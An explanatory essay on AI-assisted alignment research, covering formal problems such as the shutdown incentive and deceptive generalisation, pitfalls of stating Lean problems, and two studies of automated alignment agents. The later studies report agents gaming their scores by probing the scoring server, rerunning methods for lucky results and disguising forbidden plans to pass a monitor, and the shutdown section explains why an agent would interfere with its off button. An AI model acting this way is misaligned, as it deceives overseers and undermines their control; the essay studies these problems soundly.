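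AI has already helped with a simpler case. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) studies a version without states, in which the reward and the hypotheses are linear. Kosoy and Pathak had an efficient algorithm that repeats each action for a fixed number of rounds before learning from the results, and its regret grows like $T^{2/3}$. GPT-6 Astra, working from months of accumulated notes, improved this to $\sqrt{T}$ with an algorithm that stops repeating an action as soon as the results look surprising enough. Over a million rounds, that lowers the bound from about 10,000 to about 1,000, ignoring other factors. The paper also shows that small changes to the setting, such as replacing a ball of possible outcomes with a simplex (a many-dimensional triangle), make the problem NP-hard, meaning that an efficient algorithm for it would imply one for every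 problem in NP.

Other parts of the agenda still lack definitions. Nobody has settled what it should mean to learn well in a world with traps. Even without traps, it isn't obvious how much regret is reasonable. If all the reward lies behind a random 20-bit password, any agent needs about half a million guesses on average, even though the world is very simple to describe. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* asks for a language for hypotheses that favours simple ones and lets an agent plan optimally in polynomial time. A person or an AI would have to invent the language, but a prover could then check whether it meets the requirements.

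A regret bound also covers only how well an agent collects its reward, and an agent that is very good at collecting the wrong reward would be more dangerous. Kosoy has a proposal for an AI that learns its users' values, but it depends on parts of the theory that don't exist yet. She works on the theory first because she thinks any aspect of agency people don't understand will either be missing from an AI, which will then probably be too weak to protect anyone, or be present and probably make the AI misaligned. This seems too strong as a general rule, since engineers often control things they only partly understand. It is more convincing for learning, because an alignment method that relies on an AI learning what people want can't work if the AI doesn't learn it in time.

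### The learning coefficient

Many different settings of a neural network's weights can fit the training data equally well and still behave differently on new inputs. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe founded, predicts which of them an idealised Bayesian learner will favour. Its central quantity is the learning coefficient, written λ. Take a setting of the weights with the lowest possible loss in its neighbourhood, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is higher by less than $\epsilon$. As $\epsilon$ shrinks towards zero,

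$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(\log 1/\epsilon)^{m-1},$$

where c is a positive constant and m is a positive whole number. A lower λ means that the region of nearly optimal weights shrinks more slowly.

Two toy models each have two weights, a and b, between −1 and 1. In the first, the excess loss is $a^2+b^2$. The settings with an excess loss below 0.0001 form a small disc that covers 0.008% of the square of possible weights, and λ is 1. The second model multiplies its weights, and its excess loss is $(ab)^2$. One weight can be large as long as the other is close to zero, so the region below the same threshold runs along both axes and covers 5.6% of the square, and λ is ½. Counting weights would miss this difference.

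After n training examples, a Bayesian learner gives a region with average loss L and coefficient λ a probability roughly proportional to $e^{-nL}n^{-\lambda}$. If two regions have the same loss and their coefficients differ by 2, the one with the lower coefficient is about $10^{12}$ times more probable after a million examples. A region with a higher coefficient can still eventually become more probable if its loss is lower. For example, if its coefficient is higher by 45 and its loss is lower by 0.01, it becomes the more probable region at about 49,000 examples. The learner's behaviour may then change abruptly.

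UK AISI asks whether measuring the coefficient λ during training could predict abrupt changes in a model's honesty. The theory doesn't imply that honest behaviour has a lower λ than deception. If deceiving the supervisor fits the training data just as well and is simpler, in the sense of having a lower λ, the Bayesian learner will favour deception.

Nobody has proved that stochastic gradient descent, which trains a network by adjusting its weights in many small steps, resembles Bayesian learning closely enough for large networks. Theorists also still need to define which regions of weights count as deceptive. The learning coefficient does have a precise definition, so a prover could already work on calculating it for particular small networks.

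### Which equilibria training can reach

The theorems about debate guarantee honest answers only at an equilibrium, so UK AISI asks whether learning theory could be used to detect that training has become stuck away from one.

Training can miss the equilibrium even in a very simple game. Suppose one player chooses a number x and wants the product xy to be small, while the other chooses y and wants it to be large. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both players improve their own position in steps of size $\eta$, their numbers change as follows:

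$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta x_t.$$

The squared distance from the equilibrium, $x^2+y^2$, is multiplied by $1+\eta^2$ at every step, so the players spiral outwards. With $\eta = 0.1$, they are about 145 times as far from the equilibrium after 1,000 steps as they were at the start. Smaller steps only slow this down. But if each player responds to where the other is about to move, and $\eta$ is small, they spiral inwards and converge to the equilibrium.

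For a given game and training rule, convergence can be stated formally, and a prover could settle many such cases. To apply the results to debate between language models, theorists need a description of training that is simple enough for proofs and realistic enough to matter. For instance, UK AISI asks for a learning rate that guarantees that debate training converges to an honest equilibrium, but theorists still need to define the training process for which such a rate should exist.

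A game can also have several equilibria, some much worse than others. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, always defecting is an equilibrium, and so is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Kosoy suggests in her overview that slightly noisy players would leave the bad equilibrium. Against a constant defector, tit-for-tat loses only in the opening round, so noisy players will sometimes try it. Once enough of them do, tit-for-tat does much better than defecting. She conjectures that in every repeated game between sufficiently complex finite-state programs, such noise leads to outcomes where no player can do better without another doing worse. Once a few details are fixed, such as whether to limit the programs' memory, the conjecture needs only a proof or a counterexample.

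### The shutdown problem

An agent that pursues almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal afterwards. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues listed what people would want from an agent with a shutdown button. It should shut down when someone presses the button, and should neither prevent nor cause the press. It should build the same behaviour into any new systems it creates, and otherwise do its job well. None of the designs they examined met all of these conditions.

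The difficulty shows up in a short calculation. Suppose the agent expects a utility of $u_N$ if nobody presses the button and $u_P$ if somebody does, and the probability of a press is p. Its expected utility is

$$p\,u_P + (1-p)\,u_N.$$

If $u_N$ is 10, $u_P$ is 0 and the agent can lower p from 0.5 to 0.1, its expected utility rises from 5 to 9, so it would give up as much as 4 units of utility to interfere with the button. If $u_P$ were higher than $u_N$, it would give up utility to have someone press the button. Only an agent with $u_P = u_N$ has no incentive to influence whether the button is pressed.

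But a useful agent must prefer some outcomes to others. Let $N_1$ and $N_2$ be two outcomes in which nobody presses the button, where the agent prefers $N_2$ because its work goes better, and let P be an outcome in which it shuts down. To be neutral about the button in both cases, the agent must be indifferent between P and $N_1$, and between P and $N_2$. Indifference is transitive for an agent with a utility function, so the agent must also be indifferent between $N_1$ and $N_2$, which contradicts its preference for $N_2$.

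One response is to correct the agent's utility so that shutting down is always worth exactly as much as continuing with its current plan. This removes the agent's reason to interfere with the button, but also leaves it no reason to keep the button working or to build one into its successors. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes instead giving the agent incomplete preferences. It would prefer $N_2$ to $N_1$ but have no preference between either of them and P. This differs from indifference because a lack of preference needn't be transitive. The usual objection is that such an agent might swap $N_2$ for P and then P for $N_1$, ending up with something it likes less than what it started with. It can avoid this by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down, but then its choices depend on its past as well as on the options it has.

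A prover would find the contradiction above immediately, and people have already formalized parts of utility theory in Lean. It would be more useful to give a prover a longer list of conditions and have it find which combinations are inconsistent. People would still have to choose which condition to give up. The shutdown problem therefore still lacks a definition of preferences that make an agent safe enough around the shutdown button and still useful for work.

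### Stating the whole goal

The most ambitious proposal in this area is to specify an AI's entire goal mathematically. Orthogonal, a research organisation, wants an AI that takes as its input a goal made of mathematics, "not of human words with unspecified meaning", and pursues it. The argument is that an AI's concepts may change as it learns and improves itself. If developers define its goal using its own concept of human welfare, a later version may understand that concept differently, whereas a mathematical expression would stay the same.

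Orthogonal's best candidate for a formal goal is QACI, short for "question–answer counterfactual interval". It uses a real event in which a person receives a file containing a question and later saves a file containing an answer. The formal goal has to locate the question file within a mathematical description of the universe, replace it with a different question, and specify the answer that the person would then have written. An answer can lead to further questions, so the person can in effect think for a very long time. This process is supposed to eventually produce a description of what the AI should maximise. QACI resembles the suggestion to define alignment by what a simulation of all living people would approve of, but it starts from a single person.

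The main objection is that a goal can be exact without being the intended one. The description of the universe might pick out the wrong copy of the file, perhaps one in a simulation built to influence the answer. Or it might pick out the right person, who then reasons badly over thousands of rounds. A prover could establish that the expression has a definite value, but not that pursuing this value leads to a good world. That would require a formal statement of "a good world", and QACI exists because nobody has one.

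No real AI could compute the goal exactly, either. It would have to estimate what the person would have answered, and a poor estimate could bring back the misinterpretation that the mathematics was meant to exclude. Orthogonal accepts that it still needs a design for an AI with limited computing power that pursues the goal well enough. So the missing parts of QACI are mostly definitions, both of the goal and of the AI that would pursue it. Orthogonal puts the chance that its plan works below 50%, and perhaps below 10%.

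## How do you write a problem set that a prover cannot satisfy trivially?

The main objection to QACI is that a goal can be exact without being the intended one. This objection also applies to the entries in a question bank. A prover searches for any proof that Lean will accept, and a loophole in the statement is often the easiest route to one, so a stronger prover is more likely to find it.

### What an entry contains

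In one very small supervision problem, a supervisor sees one bit of information and asks an AI a yes-or-no question. The AI's reward depends only on that bit and the AI's answer. Is there a reward rule that always gives a higher reward for the true answer?

```
-- seen: what the supervisor observes.  truth: the right answer.
-- score seen a: the reward for answering a.
def RewardsTruth (score : Bool → Bool → ℝ) : Prop :=
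  ∀ seen truth, score seen (!truth) < score seen truth

theorem answer_yes :   ∃ score, RewardsTruth score := by sorry
theorem answer_no  : ¬ ∃ score, RewardsTruth score := by sorry
```

`Bool` is the type with the two values true and false, and `!truth` is the wrong answer. No rule that sets rewards using only the answer and the bit the supervisor sees can always reward the right answer more than the wrong one. It would have to reward "yes" more than "no" when the truth is "yes", and do the opposite when the truth is "no". But the supervisor may see the same bit in both cases, and then the rule gives the same rewards in both.

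A usable entry has six parts, and only the first three are code:

- definitions that other entries can share, here `RewardsTruth`;
- the statement, `answer_yes`;
- its negation, `answer_no`, which counts equally as an answer;
- a gloss in ordinary language, like the paragraph that introduced the question;
- the modelling assumptions, which are the premises that link the theorem to a real AI system (here, that the supervisor has no other evidence and can't check the answer later);
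- a note on what each answer would change. "Yes" would give developers a rule to try, while "no" would tell them to stop adjusting the reward and get the supervisor more information, for instance through debate.

An entry should accept a proof of the negation, because its author may not know whether the statement is true. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of conjectures about integer sequences, notes that a conjecture may also be independent of Lean's axioms, in which case neither it nor its negation can be proved. The Alignment Research Center suspects something similar of its no-coincidence conjecture, so an entry for that conjecture should include a warning.

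Negations are easy to get wrong. The negation of "every supervisor can do this" is "some supervisor can't", not "no supervisor can". If an entry's two answers are "every supervisor can" and "no supervisor can", both may be false. The correct negation can also be true for a trivial reason. For example, a claim about any number of debaters may fail only when there are zero debaters. The author then has to exclude that case and pose the problem again.

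Other questions have an object as their answer, such as "For which training methods is honesty an equilibrium?" *SAGE* (Hirtz, Jafarrahmani et al., 2026) describes three ways to write these in Lean, each with a drawback. The problem's author can put the answer into the statement, but has to know it first. The author can leave a gap in a definition, but then the prover has to edit a file it is not supposed to change. Or the author can state that an answer exists, but this may be trivial to prove. For example, "there is a set that contains exactly the training methods for which honesty is an equilibrium" is true by definition, and a prover can define the set that way without working out which methods are in it.

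AI translators often write a guessed answer into the statement. When Hirtz and colleagues had a model translate competition problems in a single step, it did this 70.9% of the time. Their system, which translates in stages and criticises the result, reduced the rate to 2.7%. For alignment questions, a guess is fine if the author makes it deliberately and says so, since refuting it would also be informative.

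### Three ways to prove something false

Each of the following theorems looks like a reasonable version of the question about rewards. Lean would accept a short proof of every one, although the answer to the original question is no.

```
theorem swapped : ∀ seen truth : Bool, ∃ score : Bool → Bool → ℝ,
    score seen (!truth) < score seen truth := by sorry

theorem contradictory (accurate : ∀ seen truth : Bool, seen = truth) :
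    ∃ score, RewardsTruth score := by sorry

def Uninformative (seen : Bool) : Prop := ∀ truth, seen ≠ truth

theorem empty : ∃ score : Bool → Bool → ℝ, ∀ seen truth,
    Uninformative seen → score seen (!truth) < score seen truth := by sorry
```

In `swapped`, the quantifiers are in the wrong order. The original requires one rule that works in every case, but this version lets the prover pick a new rule for each case. The prover can then pick the rule that assigns 1 to the truth and 0 to anything else, which a supervisor could use only if they already knew the truth.

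The hypothesis in `contradictory` was meant to be that the supervisor's observation is accurate. As written, it is that any two bits are equal, so true equals false. A prover can derive anything from this contradiction, including the claim that a good rule exists.

`empty` was meant to cover only observations that don't reveal the truth, but its definition requires the observation to differ from the truth whatever the truth is. Every bit is either true or false, so no observation can differ from both, and even a rule that never pays anything satisfies the theorem.

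These mistakes are fairly easy to find in a dozen lines, but would be much harder to find if `Uninformative` were in another file and eight other definitions depended on it.

### Checking a statement before trying to prove it

The most useful check is to give an example that meets the hypotheses and have Lean confirm that it does. Both `empty` and `contradictory` fail this check, because nobody can give an example of an uninformative observation as `empty` defines it, or prove the hypothesis of `contradictory`. The utility theorem below shows why the example should be typical rather than degenerate.

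The author should also try cases with known answers. A good rule should exist if the supervisor sees the truth itself, but not if the supervisor sees nothing. `swapped` is provable even when the supervisor sees nothing, which exposes the mistake. For debate, an obvious test is the obfuscated argument. A definition of a successful protocol is wrong if simple recursive debate satisfies it. The Alignment Research Center rejected an earlier version of its no-coincidence conjecture after a similar test.

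You can use a prover to look for contradictory hypotheses by asking it to prove both the original statement and a version with the same hypotheses and the conclusion negated. If both proofs succeed, as they would for `contradictory`, the hypotheses contradict each other. If only one succeeds, the prover may have missed a contradiction, so this test doesn't replace an example that satisfies the hypotheses. A one-line proof of a supposedly hard problem is another reason to reread the statement.

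Anyone can declare a new axiom in a Lean file, and the kernel will accept it. Lean's command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a proof relies on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs at most three standard axioms, and a leftover `sorry` appears as an additional one. The automated checks that Jana and colleagues use reject a proof as incomplete if it contains a `sorry` or relies on a non-standard axiom.

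Two people can formalize the same gloss independently, then prove that their definitions apply to exactly the same objects. Proving that their final theorems are equivalent is not enough, because a prover can do that for any two theorems by proving each one separately. The comparison is weaker if both people used the same AI model, which may have misread the gloss the same way twice.

Some mistakes will remain after all this, so a bank needs a way to correct its entries. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) is a collection of mathematical problems in Lean, including many open conjectures. It keeps changing, but it also has frozen, numbered subsets for comparing AI systems. An alignment bank could do the same, so that when somebody corrects a definition of "supervisor", people can still see which proofs used the old one.

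### How often formal statements are wrong

Formal statements have often been wrong even for problems with well-known answers. The benchmark miniF2F contains 488 problems, mostly from competitions, each stated in ordinary language and in Lean. Developers of AI provers have used it for years. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) found that the two versions disagreed for more than half of the problems, and they corrected over 300 Lean statements.

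Sixteen of the problems were unprovable, some because of a missing bracket. Ospanov and colleagues classified 169 as simplified, almost half of them excessively. The Lean version of a simplified problem might leave out part of the goal, add a helpful assumption, or cover only non-negative numbers when the original was about all real numbers. An unprovable statement wastes a prover's time, but a simplified one is worse because a prover can succeed without solving the original problem. On 36 of the excessively simplified problems, one prover's score fell from 26 to 7 after the corrections.

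AI judges missed many such translation errors. A language-model judge approved about 97% of one system's translations, but Lean experts approved 66%. These errors also lower the accuracy of a full pipeline. A system that translates with 97% accuracy and proves with about 70% accuracy should solve roughly 68% of the problems. Ospanov and colleagues combined two systems with these published scores, compared the final theorems with the original problems, and found that the combination solved 34.8%.

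Newer systems are better at competition problems. Hirtz and colleagues' system produced a faithful statement within four attempts for 73.3% of the problems in one benchmark, compared with 42.0% for another group's model trained specially for the task. But an automated judge decided which statements were faithful, so the real figures may be lower.

Research mathematics is harder to formalize correctly: in the research-level benchmark that Jana and colleagues cite, fewer than one in five of the best agent's statements that compiled had the right meaning. They also cite an expert review of Claude's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, which found that the model was good at repairing proofs but wrote poor definitions. An alignment theorist would need a model to write good definitions more than to repair proofs.

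The risk of misstating a problem depends heavily on its subject matter. For *OEIS Open*, researchers had Gemini choose 500 conjectures from a collection of 2,649, and a Gemini-based agent wrote them in Lean. The benchmark's paper describes the risk of misstatement as relatively low because the conjectures mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations, and don't depend on long chains of definitions. Alignment statements do depend on such chains. If a statement uses ten new definitions, and each independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%.

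Sharing definitions, which makes a large bank practical, has a mixed effect on this risk. If fifty questions use the same definition of "supervisor", more people will read it, so someone is more likely to notice a mistake. But a mistake that nobody notices puts all fifty answers in doubt.

### A theorem about "aligned" preferences

These mistakes also appear in work much closer to alignment. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) presents a Lean proof of the 1944 von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem as a foundation for AI alignment. The theorem is about an agent that chooses between lotteries, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. If the agent's preferences meet a few conditions, it behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function.

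One of the conditions is continuity. If an agent prefers lottery p to q and q to r, then some mixture of p and r with enough weight on p must be better than q, and some other mixture must be worse than q. Li's version requires only that p be at least as good as q, so it also applies when q is p itself. In that case, some mixture of p and r must be strictly better than p, even though r is worse than p. One of Li's lemmas shows that this is impossible.

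Therefore, the only agent that satisfies the axioms as the paper prints them is one that is indifferent between all lotteries. The theorem is still true, because a constant utility function describes that agent, but it no longer applies to any agent that prefers one lottery to another. Li illustrates the theorem with a traveller who assigns a utility of 1 to Paris, 0.7 to Rome and 0 to a remote village. This traveller violates the printed axioms, since no gamble between Paris and the village is better than a certain trip to Paris.

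The indifferent agent meets the axioms, so asking for just any example would not have caught this mistake. Checking the axioms against the traveller would have caught it, as would comparing them with *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (2018), an earlier formalization in Isabelle, another proof assistant. In the file with the main proof, *Theory Neumann_Morgenstern_Utility_Theorem*, Parsert requires only that some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q, and allows the mixture to put all its weight on p. Parsert also proves the converse, that every agent that maximises expected utility over a finite set of outcomes meets the conditions. An attempt to prove the converse for Li's axioms would have failed at the continuity condition. Li calls this condition more precise than the classical one, but proves equivalence with the classical form only for a different axiom.

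The paper then defines a structure, `AlignedAIPreferences`, that combines the axioms with two conditions Li calls a safety constraint and a deference principle.

The safety constraint requires that for every lottery with some chance of a catastrophe, there is a lottery that the AI likes at least as much. The original lottery always qualifies, so every AI passes. Requiring a strictly better lottery would not help much. Suppose an AI assigns a utility of 1 to success, 0.9 to a catastrophe and 0 to a quiet day. It prefers certain success to any lottery that risks a catastrophe, so it would pass even though it prefers a catastrophe to a quiet day.

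According to Li's explanation, the deference principle makes the AI prefer p to q if people prefer p to everything they prefer q to. The code swaps p and q, so it requires the AI to rank p at least as high as q when people favour q. It also lets whoever builds the structure choose the "human preferences", and for any AI, some choice satisfies the condition. The definition of "aligned" therefore doesn't exclude any AI that meets the axioms. Fixing this would require correcting the order of p and q and specifying the human preferences in advance.

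Li also claims that a reward model learned from human choices will rank lotteries consistently. The code declares this as an axiom instead of proving it, and treats any dataset with at least one comparison as covering enough preferences. The axiom is also false as written. The structure for reward models uses expected utility only by default, and a user can replace it with a ranking that covers just the lotteries in the data. The axiom implies that this ranking covers all lotteries, which is a contradiction, so anyone who uses the axiom can prove anything. Li describes some of these definitions as simplified or as placeholders in the comments, but promises "mathematically rigorous safety guarantees" in the surrounding text.

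Names such as `safetyConstraint` have no effect on what Lean checks. An author can quickly test a definition by replacing every suggestive name with a neutral one and asking a colleague what the definition requires.

### The Alignment Project's questions

As part of its Alignment Project, UK AISI publishes lists of research questions that theorists could turn into entries. The learning theory list covers training dynamics, generalisation, scalable oversight and worst-case robustness. For each area, it summarises the problem, explains why it matters, and gives some established subproblems and some questions on which UK AISI knows of no earlier work. The list therefore already provides much of the gloss and some of the note on what an answer would change.

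It is much further from supplying formal statements. The first three areas contain 26 numbered questions, all in prose. About a third ask for a bound, a guarantee or a formal definition. A prover couldn't settle many of the others because they are partly or wholly empirical, such as why some batch sizes work better than others.

One of the more mathematical questions asks how quickly models forget safety constraints during further fine-tuning, and whether theory can give an upper bound on the rate. To formalize it, a theorist has to decide what a model, a constraint and forgetting are. In the simplest version, a model has a vector of weights w and gives each input x the score $w \cdot x$. The safety constraint is that dangerous inputs never score above zero. Suppose that these inputs have length at most R and initially score at most −m, and that each training step moves the weights by a distance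 of at most δ. After t steps,

$$w_t \cdot x \le -m + t\,\delta R,$$

so the model can't violate the constraint during the first $m/(\delta R)$ steps. With m = 1, R = 10 and δ = 0.001, the guarantee lasts for 100 steps.

This is a correct upper bound on forgetting, its hypotheses are consistent, and a student could prove it in a line. But it is useless for a fine-tuning run of several thousand steps, and it would still satisfy an entry that requires only that a bound exist. The author therefore has to specify how good the bound must be, for example by requiring it to stay below zero for 10,000 steps if the new training data differ from the dangerous inputs by a stated amount. The author also has to replace $w \cdot x$ with something that behaves more like a language model.

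Another question on the list is harder to begin. UK AISI describes a hypothesis that true explanations are more consistent with one another than deceptive ones, so adding rules that debaters must follow would shrink the space of false arguments faster than the space of true ones, and it asks researchers to formalize this. They would need a way to measure the size of a space of arguments, and their choice of measure could decide the answer. If every argument counts equally, long strings of nonsense that no debater would use might dominate the measure. If arguments count in proportion to how often a particular model produces them, the result depends on the model. A prover could settle the question under either measure, but the theorist first has to justify choosing one.

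## What has AI-assisted alignment research achieved so far?

The clearest example of AI proving something new in alignment theory is GPT-6 Astra's improvement of Kosoy and Pathak's regret bound from $T^{2/3}$ to $\sqrt{T}$. Kosoy and Pathak posed the problem, and the target was unusually clear because it is easy to tell whether a new bound has a smaller exponent.

This is one improvement to a special case within one research agenda. Nothing in alignment theory is comparable to OpenAI's October release of results on 372 open problems. There may be other small results, but theorists don't have to mention when a lemma came from a model, and without such credits nobody can count what AI has contributed. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* argues that attribution should honestly reflect how a result was produced.

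Resolution, the best-funded group, had little to report when it announced its grant. It wrote that frontier systems could now make "nontrivial theoretical progress", but that it would seek more funding "once we demonstrate success" with partly automated research. Irving told 80,000 Hours that models are already very good at proving conjectures and finding counterexamples, but he gave no example of an alignment theorem that a model had found.

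AI has achieved more in alignment research where a computer can score experiments.

### Training a strong model with a weak one

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes giving an open problem to nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, which often contain mistakes. This problem stands in for people supervising an AI smarter than they are. The weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong one had four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies was better.

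Wen and colleagues score a method by the share of the performance gap it recovers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{a - a_{\text{weak}}}{a_{\text{true}} - a_{\text{weak}}}.$$

Here $a$ is the strong model's accuracy with the method, $a_{\text{weak}}$ is the weak model's accuracy, and $a_{\text{true}}$ is the strong model's accuracy when trained on correct labels. If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels, a score of 0.23 means an accuracy of 64.6%, and a score of 0.97 means 79.4%.

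Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. However, the agents worked for a total of 800 hours, compared with 112 for the two researchers if they worked eight hours a day. The agents were also free to invent methods.

Each agent worked in its own sandbox and sent its predictions to a server that returned only a score. The agents shared their findings on a forum. The agents did much better when each started with a different research direction, because otherwise they soon all worked on the same few ideas. One of their odder methods, which scored 0.75, kept only the half of the training examples whose labels best fitted the way the strong model already grouped similar examples. Wen and colleagues call this idea "alien" but could still understand it. They say that checking the agents'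 methods took far less time than inventing them would have.

The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem, none of which the researchers had predicted. In a mathematics task, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so they could ignore the weak model. In a coding task, they ran the programs to see which ones worked. They also extracted correct labels from the server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was extremely low, around ten for hundreds of hours of work.

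Wen and colleagues therefore ran the search on the chat task and kept the other two, mathematics and code, for testing. The best method worked on both, while another worked only on mathematics. They then took a method that had earlier scored 0.78 and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they drew out the model's own judgements badly and that a better attempt might work. The agents have nearly solved a small version of the problem, but nobody has yet shown that their solution helps with a large model.

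### Fixing ten known failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested agents on something closer to everyday alignment work. It covered ten ways in which models misbehave, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would reduce it in a small open model. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents were not allowed to copy a stronger model's behaviour or use benchmark data.

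The scoring made it hard to succeed by specialising in one test. Each failure had three to five benchmarks. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect result a method closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean of those fractions. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 33%. They also disqualified any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, college-level knowledge or following instructions.

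For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing kept working on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also helped in almost all tests with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

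For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents overtook the researchers after 6.4 hours on average. Model use cost about $4 an hour per agent, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

The contest between the human researchers and the agents was uneven, and Chen and colleagues say they don't treat it as a direct comparison. The human researchers couldn't revise an idea after seeing its results. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the tests of general ability. Since failing a single benchmark gives a score of zero, some of those ideas might have needed only a small correction. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally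 good, and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average. The results on the unseen benchmark are good evidence that the agents' methods work, but they don't show how much better those methods are than what people would have found with the same number of attempts.

Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. In the April study, assigned directions helped a lot, but they were vague. Results got much worse when Wen and colleagues gave agents specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. The human ideas in the August study were also specific, and every agent had read a survey of the literature before it started. So the two studies may be consistent despite seeming to conflict, if agents benefit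 from exploring different directions but not from following someone else's detailed plan. In both studies, people had already made the more important choices of what problem to work on and how to score it.

The most ambitious experiment used a weaker model to improve a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best dataset had only 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, with full alignment training, scored 72%. This is impressive for so little data, but Sonnet had spent the whole time optimising for this audit, and the early version already had some alignment training. The experiment doesn't show that 2,400 examples could replace the rest of that training, which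 has to cover more than ten kinds of behaviour.

Some agents cheated here too. A monitor caught 39 cases among 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent reran the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Other agents imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan so that it would pass review. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from these attempts. However, the monitor was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed tricks that this model doesn't recognise as cheating. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and that a model that optimised harder for its score might manipulate the evaluation itself.

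They also did not test whether the improvements survive a lot of further reinforcement learning on other tasks, as they would have to in a commercial model. They warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. The words "well-characterized" in the paper's title reflect this limit, but the blog version's broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, omits them.

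### Whether experiments can do the same job as proofs

Resolution wants to automate theory partly because theory has "more sources of ground truth than empirical metric climbing". The two Anthropic studies show that AI can also make progress on alignment using benchmark scores, which, like proof checks, come back quickly and need no human judge. Feedback from these scores led to useful training methods before provers had done much for alignment theory.

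A score is less reliable feedback than a Lean proof check. An agent that tests a useless method 150 times will probably get a good score at some point, whereas Lean will reject a faulty proof every time. But Lean doesn't protect against a badly chosen statement, just as a scoring server doesn't protect against a badly chosen benchmark. The agents that ran the programs in the coding task exploited a flaw in the task, much as a prover does when it derives a theorem from contradictory hypotheses.

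Trying a method on new data or a larger model is a good way for experimenters to discover such mistakes. That is how Wen and colleagues learned that one of their methods failed on code. Theorists can check a definition against cases with known answers, but they have to think of those cases first.

The main weakness of experiments is that they need a model that already has the problem. For this reason, Irving objects to relying on today's models, which people can still supervise. The weak-to-strong experiments use a weaker model to imitate a supervisor who is less capable than the model being supervised, but people can easily check both models' answers.

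In debate, for example, current models can argue back and forth for only a couple of turns before their accuracy collapses, according to Irving. We therefore can't learn much from experiments with them about the obfuscated arguments a superintelligent debater might build over dozens of turns. A theorem about debate can cover any number of turns. Theory could answer questions like this before experiments can, while experiments are already well ahead on sycophancy and jailbreaks.

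### Why alignment theory has fewer results

AI has produced fewer results in alignment theory than in other mathematics partly because there are fewer questions to answer. Mathematicians have long lists of open problems, and OpenAI's ten advances include answers to numbers 146, 180 and 183 on a list of Erdős problems. In the first three areas of UK AISI's learning theory list, only eight or nine questions ask for a bound, a guarantee or a formal definition. At the success rate it had before its October release, OpenAI's system could be expected to answer at most one of these, even if they were already written in Lean. A short list of results therefore isn't good evidence that AI is worse at alignment theory than at other mathematics.

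Missing definitions are probably the larger obstacle. Kosoy and Pathak had precise definitions before GPT-6 Astra helped them. In the experimental studies, benchmarks that other researchers had already built, such as MASK for deception and HarmBench for jailbreaks, served a similar purpose. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents have nothing to optimise if a failure has no benchmark. In all three cases, AI made progress after people had settled what would count as success.

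The no-coincidence conjecture looks like an exception. The Alignment Research Center formulated it precisely in 2023, and nobody has settled it in the three years since. But it may be unprovable, and it has had little attention, even from the Center, which wrote when it published the conjecture that it had not worked on the problem directly for a while.

Limited access to the best models is a less convincing explanation for the shortage of modest results. Resolution expects AI companies to withhold some of their strongest models from outside organisations, or to share them only with those that have very good security, but models that anyone can use are already strong enough to produce such results. Scientific American describes two researchers, Ragavan and Sahai, who heard the same open question at the Simons Institute, a centre for theoretical computer science. Later that month, Ragavan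 submitted a paper with a proof, and Sahai and a colleague submitted theirs on the same day. Both papers credited the core ideas to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, which OpenAI had just released.

The same example makes it hard to blame a lack of time, at least for questions whose terms are already defined. Time matters more when a theorist has to write the definitions first. Irving says that experimental research on personas is only a year or two old and that nobody has spent long on a theory of them. Resolution has existed for only a few months and has spent some of that time hiring.

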